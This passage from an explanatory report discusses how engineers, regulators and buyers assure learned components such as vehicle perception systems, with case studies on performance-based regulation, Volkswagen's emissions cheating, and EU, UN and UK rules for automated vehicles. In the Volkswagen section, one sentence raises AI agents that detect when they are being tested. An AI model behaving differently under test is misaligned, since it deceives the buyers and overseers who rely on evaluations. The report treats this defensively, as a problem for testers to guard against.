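Engineers can reduce the unknown 2% by adding a runtime monitor, which checks whether the assumptions hold while the system operates. Suppose the monitor detects 90% of the encounters outside the assumed conditions, and the car always responds safely to those, for example by slowing down in the rain. Then 0.2% of encounters remain unknown, and the bound falls from 0.021 to about 0.003. If the monitor detects half, the bound is 0.011.

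The TaxiNet study added a monitor that looks for patterns inside the network that often accompany errors. The monitor accepted 82.1% of the images, and accuracy on those was somewhat higher, at 76% instead of 70% for the aircraft's heading. When the monitor rejects an image, the system takes another, and it gives up after a set number of rejections. The calculated chance of giving up was very small, but the calculation assumes that successive images are independent. With a limit of three rejections, that chance would be 0.179³, or about 0.6%, at each reading. Images taken a moment apart often share the same glare, so the system could give up much more often on a real aircraft.

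*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) lets a system act on uncertain images but restricts its actions. The vision system returns a set of possible positions, large enough to include the true one in, say, 95% of cases. A shield then permits only actions that are acceptable for every position in the set. In a simulated taxiing task, this generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. But when the sets had to include the true position in 99% or more of cases, they grew so large that the robot often had no permitted action left. A robot on a taxiway could then stop and call for help, but a car in fast traffic may not be able to.

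The 95% figure also holds only for images like those used to set it. Scarbro and colleagues placed the robot at random points, but when the robot moves, its own actions determine where it goes, so it sees a different mix of views. They suggest collecting new images with the shield switched on and repeating the process. They leave a safety guarantee for the complete system to future work.

### The National Academies' position

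The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends changing the V-model rather than abandoning it. It describes scenario-driven development as promising. In this approach, engineers would divide the operating conditions into scenarios, then specify how much training data each learned component needs for each scenario and how varied that data must be. They could require lower error rates in scenarios where mistakes do more harm, even if those scenarios are rare. A separate team would collect its own data for verification.

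According to the report, learned components will keep making errors, so each one should output an estimate of its uncertainty and the rest of the system should respond to it. For example, a car that can't identify an object 100 m ahead should slow down and look again. The report also calls for monitors that detect unfamiliar objects and departures from the operating conditions.

These monitors are often learned components themselves. Engineers test them on unfamiliar examples they have collected and have to assume that future ones will be similar. According to the report, nobody can check this assumption before deployment. The 90% in the monitor example is therefore much harder to justify than the brakes' failure rate. The report also concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical methods discount rare events. Contracts can limit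 the consequences of that weakness, but they don't remove it.

### What contracts repair

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, doubt that traditional safety engineering applies to learned systems in open environments, because it relies on human backup, predictable behaviour and well-defined operating conditions. An emergency brake, for example, has to act faster than a human could take over, and nobody can list everything that may happen on a street. They also describe complex systems whose behaviour engineers can't predict from the parts and their interactions.

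Contracts solve part of this problem because engineers have to write the interactions down. For example, the learned component adds 1 m to its distance estimates because sensor A reads 2 m short. If the component's contract states that it assumes a reading 2 m short, engineers can see that repairing the sensor breaks this assumption, and they know to retrain the component. If nobody noticed the hidden correction, the contract won't include it, and the repair will cause the same error as before. Perception contracts also make it easier to specify a detector, because engineers check the permitted errors against the requirement on the vehicle. Engineers still need labelled examples to show that the detector's errors stay within the permitted range.

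Contracts can't correct a requirement that omits something people care about, and they can't stop pedestrians from learning to trust automated cars and stepping out closer to them. A monitor could detect that change only if someone had thought to record how far away pedestrians are when they first appear.

Outcome data can reveal such a change even if nobody foresaw it. The composed contracts limit failures to about 21 in 1,000 encounters. If a fleet fails in 40 of its first 1,000, chance is very unlikely to be the reason, so either a component has broken its contract or engineers were wrong about the conditions. They can then use the component records to tell which.

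## How do regulators and buyers use outcome and scenario requirements?

Regulators and buyers usually know less about a system than its builder does. A carmaker, for example, can compare its fleet's crashes with its component records to find out what went wrong. A requirement is of little use to regulators and buyers if they can't tell whether the builder has met it.

### Three kinds of rule

A regulator who wants cars to stop for pedestrians can prescribe a design, require a result, or require the carmaker to manage the risk.

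| Kind of rule | Example | What the regulator must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Every car has a camera and a radar | Whether the parts are there |
| Performance | Cars touch at most one pedestrian per 10 million km | Contacts and distance, over enough driving |
| Management | The carmaker looks for hazards, deals with them and monitors its cars | Whether this process would catch the hazards that matter |

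A design rule that requires particular sensors is easy to enforce, but a car that has them can still hit people, and the rule excludes builders who could do better with other equipment. A performance rule leaves the design open, but it works only as well as regulators can measure performance. *Management-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Lazer, describes a third kind of rule, which requires companies to plan for a public goal but lets them choose how to reach it. Regulators of automated cars often ask companies to present this planning as a safety case, which takes much more expertise to judge than checking that a car has radar.

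Meat inspection in the United States illustrates the difficulty. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes a system introduced in 1997, in which processors identify where contamination could enter and control those points. Government inspectors still examine carcasses and test for salmonella, but much of their work is now checking the company's plan, and many lacked the microbiology training to do so. Inspectors failed to act on repeated problems at a ConAgra beef plant from January 2001, and in the summer of 2002 the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an E. coli outbreak.

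*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) classifies performance rules by features such as how specific the required result is, how close it is to the regulator's real goal, and who has to prove compliance. An outcome requirement is a performance rule whose required result is close to that goal. Coglianese finds that the reasons for preferring performance rules are still largely theoretical, because few researchers have studied how they work in practice.

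The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) describes one common fault, tunnel vision. American regulators once required medicine containers that children couldn't open. Adults struggled with them too, and some left the bottles open, which made poisoning more likely. An early airbag standard used crash-test dummies the size of an average man, and airbags that passed put children and smaller adults at extra risk. The container rule didn't limit a side effect, much like a collision limit that ignores needless braking, and the airbag rule covered too few scenarios.

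### Leaking buildings in New Zealand

In January 1993, New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code. The aim, according to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, was to encourage innovation and efficiency. Builders could use new materials and methods if the finished building met the code's objectives, and many chose cheaper cladding that resembled plaster. Damp problems began to appear in the mid-1990s, and by 2003 some reports put the number of affected homes as high as 18,000. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the total liability.

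As May recounts, an official review found that the code had no performance objective for shelter and too little detail about moisture from outside. There were no approved methods for keeping a building watertight, and neither local councils nor private certifiers could judge how the new cladding would perform. The law did not require inspections during construction, when inspectors could still have seen behind the panels.

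Walls that would later leak looked no different from sound ones when finished, so builders could put up many more before the first ones failed. Information about failures travelled slowly. Regulatory Toolkit's *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* attributes this to weak feedback from the local authorities that applied the code. Developers could also choose a lenient district, and then choose between the council and a private certifier, which pushed standards down.

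When the damage became clear, several large building firms went into receivership because of the expected repair costs. Insurers stopped covering certifiers, who could not legally work without insurance. Many owners sued their councils because the law had given owners no specific protection against defects. Each building had a formally responsible party, but often that party could not pay.

May doubts that the old rules would have prevented the leaks. Vancouver had similar trouble with cladding under more prescriptive rules, but the authorities there suspended its use until they had updated the building code. May thinks the crisis came from New Zealand's particular system, which let the problem grow, and not from performance rules as such. A comparison with a few other places can't prove this, but his explanation fits the details, since better inspection would have been possible under either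 kind of rule. New Zealand drew a similar conclusion. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes the system it adopted in 2004 as still performance-based but more conservative.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Limits on car exhaust are the standard example of a performance rule, because carmakers may meet them however they like. The limits apply to an output of the car rather than to the outcome people want, which is clean air. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measured the exhaust in a laboratory, so its approval rested on a small set of known scenarios.

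Some of Volkswagen's diesel engines could not meet American emissions limits without losing performance. As Resources' *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions* explains, the company installed a device to get round the laboratory test. The cars ran cleanly when their software recognised a test and emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road. This went on for seven years and came to light after researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars with portable instruments on board.

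The EPA had already dealt with a similar case in the 1990s, when truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* describes engines that passed the test, but their computers allegedly changed the fuel mix after a period on the road to make the engines more responsive. The case ended in an $83 million settlement in 1998. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the later judgment against Volkswagen at $14.7 billion.

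New Zealand had no good measurement, while the EPA had a precise one taken in the wrong conditions. The delay was also easier to avoid, because an instrument can measure a car's exhaust during a single drive, whereas a wall takes years to rot. Accountability worked better in one respect, since one company was to blame and could pay, although it paid only after the pollution had happened. AI agents that detect when they are being tested create the same problem for buyers who rely on tests, and buyers can apply the same remedy by measuring some of the results in ordinary use, without warning.

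A test can also mislead when nobody cheats. To calculate the official carbon dioxide emissions of a plug-in hybrid, EU regulators assume how much of its distance it will cover on electricity. Owners charge their cars less than this assumes, so the cars burn more fuel. In Zave and Jackson's terms, D is false. Fakti's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids* reports a claim by the campaign group Transport & Environment that real emissions are on average six times the official figure. The European Commission acknowledges a significant difference, but having outcome data does not oblige a regulator to use them, and in November 2026 the Commission proposed waiting until 2030 to tighten the calculation for hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km.

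### European approval of automated vehicles

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, combines performance requirements, test scenarios and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. It gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may justify a different measure. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle type meets this limit takes 30 million hours of operation without a death. The regulation originally allowed only 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year. If 1,500 cars each drove ten hours a day, they would need about five and a half years to drive that long, so approval has to rest mainly on other evidence.

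The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself after its driver gets out. These rules contain every kind of requirement:

- **Outcome:** the car must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path in the direction of travel.
- **Scenario:** testers place an object on the car's route in up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the top of a ramp. Other tests include people and vehicles that cross in front of the car.
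- **Component:** in cars that people can also drive, steering and brakes must meet existing UN regulations.
- **Process:** an operating manual must assign responsibilities and include a way to assess planned changes to the operating conditions.

The car may not exceed 30 km/h, so a ban on all such collisions is much more realistic than it would be on a city street.

The manufacturer specifies the test object, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A system that can't detect a crawling toddler could therefore be tested with a larger dummy, unless the approval authority objects. The authority sets the pass criteria and can ask for more scenarios, but it needs enough expertise to do so. A manufacturer that can choose between national authorities also has the same opportunity as New Zealand's developers.

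The new rules took effect on 24 March 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), they remove the limit on numbers for valet parking but keep it for other uses, such as robotaxis. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* reports that European Parliament committees backed mutual recognition of national permits for automated vehicles in November, so further changes may follow.

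### The UN regulation

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two parallel texts on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. One belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals. The other is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China, and each country decides how to bring the regulation into national law.

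That vote alone had not made either text binding on manufacturers by early December 2026. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation under that agreement takes effect around the end of January 2027.

Both texts rely mainly on process requirements. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the January draft, under which manufacturers need an audited safety management system and a safety case showing that the car poses no unreasonable risk. They support the safety case with simulation, track tests and road tests, then monitor the cars in use and report safety problems. The draft also requires a safety data recorder. It states some outcomes, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but sets no numerical limits. The American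 braking standard differs because US law requires such standards to be specific and objective.

A regulator who sets a numerical safety target has to say how many deaths are acceptable. In a survey May cites, only 20% of American officials who help write building codes were comfortable naming an acceptable loss of life. The UN rules avoid giving a number by referring to "unreasonable risk", so the approval authority decides how much risk is acceptable when it assesses a safety case, and the public text does not state the limit. Two authorities could therefore accept quite different risks without either breaking the rules.

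### The careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the country's roads safer overall. The Act leaves most technical detail to later rules. Parliament passed it in May 2024, but in June 2025 the government expected to implement it fully only in the second half of 2027.

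The UN regulation uses nearly the same standard, "competent and careful". UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises guidance on it that the UK proposed in May 2026. Manufacturers would explain how they apply the standard, and could use either a reference driver or a behaviour-based approach.

A regulator who looks at behaviour before the emergency could fail a car that would pass a comparison of reactions. For example, a reference driver who takes 1.2 s to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs 28.7 m to stop from 50 km/h. When the child steps out 25 m ahead, this driver would still be travelling at about 28 km/h on impact. An automated car that did the same would match the reference driver. But a careful driver might have slowed to 40 km/h beside the parked van, and would then have stopped within about 21 m.

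The standard is stricter than the average human crash rate that Waymo uses, but harder to measure.

| | EU 2022/1426 | UN regulation | UK Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario evidence | Listed tests, adapted to the operating conditions | Track, road and simulated tests that the manufacturer must justify | Left to later rules |
| Outcome | Collision avoidance and an indicative death rate | No unreasonable risk, and at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and safer roads overall |
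| Component evidence | For valet parking, steering and brakes | Data recorder | Left to later rules |
| Process evidence | Safety management system | Safety management system, safety case and monitoring | Government monitoring, and a company responsible for how the car drives |
| Status | In force | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force | Law since 2024, with full implementation planned for late 2027 |

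### Test guidance for the US armed forces

A buyer faces many of the same problems before accepting a system. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), public guidance for government test teams, concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because their outputs are hard to predict, small changes in input can matter, and developers alter the systems quickly. It treats learned models separately from ordinary rule-based software, for which it identifies no unique difficulty in translating specifications from the component to the system.

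The guidebook covers tests of the training data, the model and the complete system. It is part of a wider programme under which testers should keep checking whether a system, such as an air force's software for predicting aircraft pump failures, serves its mission.

| Level | What testers could ask |
|---|---|
| Model | How often does it predict a failure correctly on maintenance records it has not seen? |
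| System | Does the warning reach a mechanic in time, and does the mechanic trust it no more than it deserves? |
| Mission | Are more aircraft ready to fly? |

A better model might not change the last answer if the base has no spare pumps. The buyer could not tell from the mission result alone whether the model or the supply of pumps was at fault, and so needs all three levels.

The guidebook also recommends that testers help write the requirements and check whether each one is testable in principle and whether a test programme for it would be workable. A limit of one contact per 10 million km is testable in principle, but a buyer with a single prototype could not practically verify it.

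The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains why the US Department of the Air Force (DAF) needed to change its test methods. The DAF traditionally tests systems in two separate phases. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specifications and contract, and operational testing checks whether representative users can do their job with it in realistic conditions. These phases correspond roughly to verification and validation. A system that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing.

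The committee found that this sequence had worked on most systems for 70 years but fails for AI. Deployed models are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data, and developers must then retrain and retest them. The committee therefore wants testing to continue once systems are in use. It also found that the department had no standard, repeatable process for acquiring and sustaining AI, and that commercial products could not support its training needs, partly because many units work without a fast data connection.

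The most practical consequence for buyers is that they have to require suitable data recording before anyone builds the hardware, because a system can be retrained on its failures only if it records them. The recordings also let buyers check outcomes later. Buyers who leave recording out of the contract may have to rely on the supplier's account of them.

### Who answers for a failure?

Suppose a city hires an operator to run automated shuttles and specifies only a limit on contacts with pedestrians. The operator buys the shuttles from a manufacturer, which gets the detector from one supplier and the brakes from another. Two years later, the city resurfaces a street with asphalt that is slippery when wet, and a shuttle hits somebody in the rain even though its detector and brakes both met their requirements.

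The city has a simple case under a pure outcome contract, because the operator promised the result and must answer for it. The operator will reply that the city changed the road. If the contract has no terms on road surfaces, a court may have to decide who accepted that risk. If it covers only roads with a stated level of grip, the operator has a good defence, and the city has less protection than it may have thought.

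European valet parking rules deal with part of this problem by making the manufacturer solely responsible for compliance, whoever else helps to run the system. The manufacturer has to make arrangements with its suppliers, for example through contracts or clearly defined interfaces. An injured person therefore doesn't need to find out which supplier wrote the detector. The manufacturer can recover the cost from a supplier that breached its component contract.

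A buyer could adopt the same structure and also require whoever controls a condition to report changes to it. The city would have to tell the operator about the new asphalt before the shuttles used it. Nobody controls some changes, such as pedestrians gradually learning to step out closer to automated cars, so the contract should also name who watches for these and who pays for the response.

The party responsible for an outcome must be able to pay if it is not achieved. A contract can require insurance, but this may not be enough. Regulatory Toolkit finds that insurance and liability law had limited ability to identify and price the main causes of leaks in New Zealand buildings. An insurer with little experience of a new AI system may similarly charge too little, then withdraw when claims arrive.

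### New designs and late evidence

The main argument for outcome rules is that regulators rarely know the best design in advance. If a rule prescribed radar, a builder would have to wait for a new rule even if it could detect pedestrians more reliably without radar. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, says well-written performance standards are often more effective and efficient than prescriptive ones, though it notes that few rules are purely one or the other. May finds that outcome rules fairly predictably increase flexibility, but expects most other effects to depend on how a regulator runs the system. Companies have little reason to exceed the minimum, and large companies may find it easier than small ones to develop an alternative design.

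The main argument against outcome rules is that people may be harmed before anyone knows a design has failed. The size of this risk depends on how long a fault takes to appear and how quickly the design is deployed. If builders use a faulty design in 3,000 homes a year and the fault takes five years to appear, about 15,000 homes will have it by then. If a fault appears after six months in a vehicle type limited to 1,500 registrations a year, about 750 vehicles will have it.

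A cap on sales helps less with software, because an update can put a new fault into every car in a fleet overnight. So a regulator or buyer who relies on outcomes should also limit how many cars receive a major update at first, and require the operator to report results before the rest receive it.

Scenarios can provide some evidence before any harm occurs. One performance-based code requires American fire engineers to evaluate a building's design in eight specified fire scenarios. The method depends on computer models, and May cites critics who doubt that these models can predict how a fire will spread or how frightened people will behave. A building that passes the simulated scenarios still gets inspections, and it would be reckless to drop the inspections because the predicted outcome looked good.
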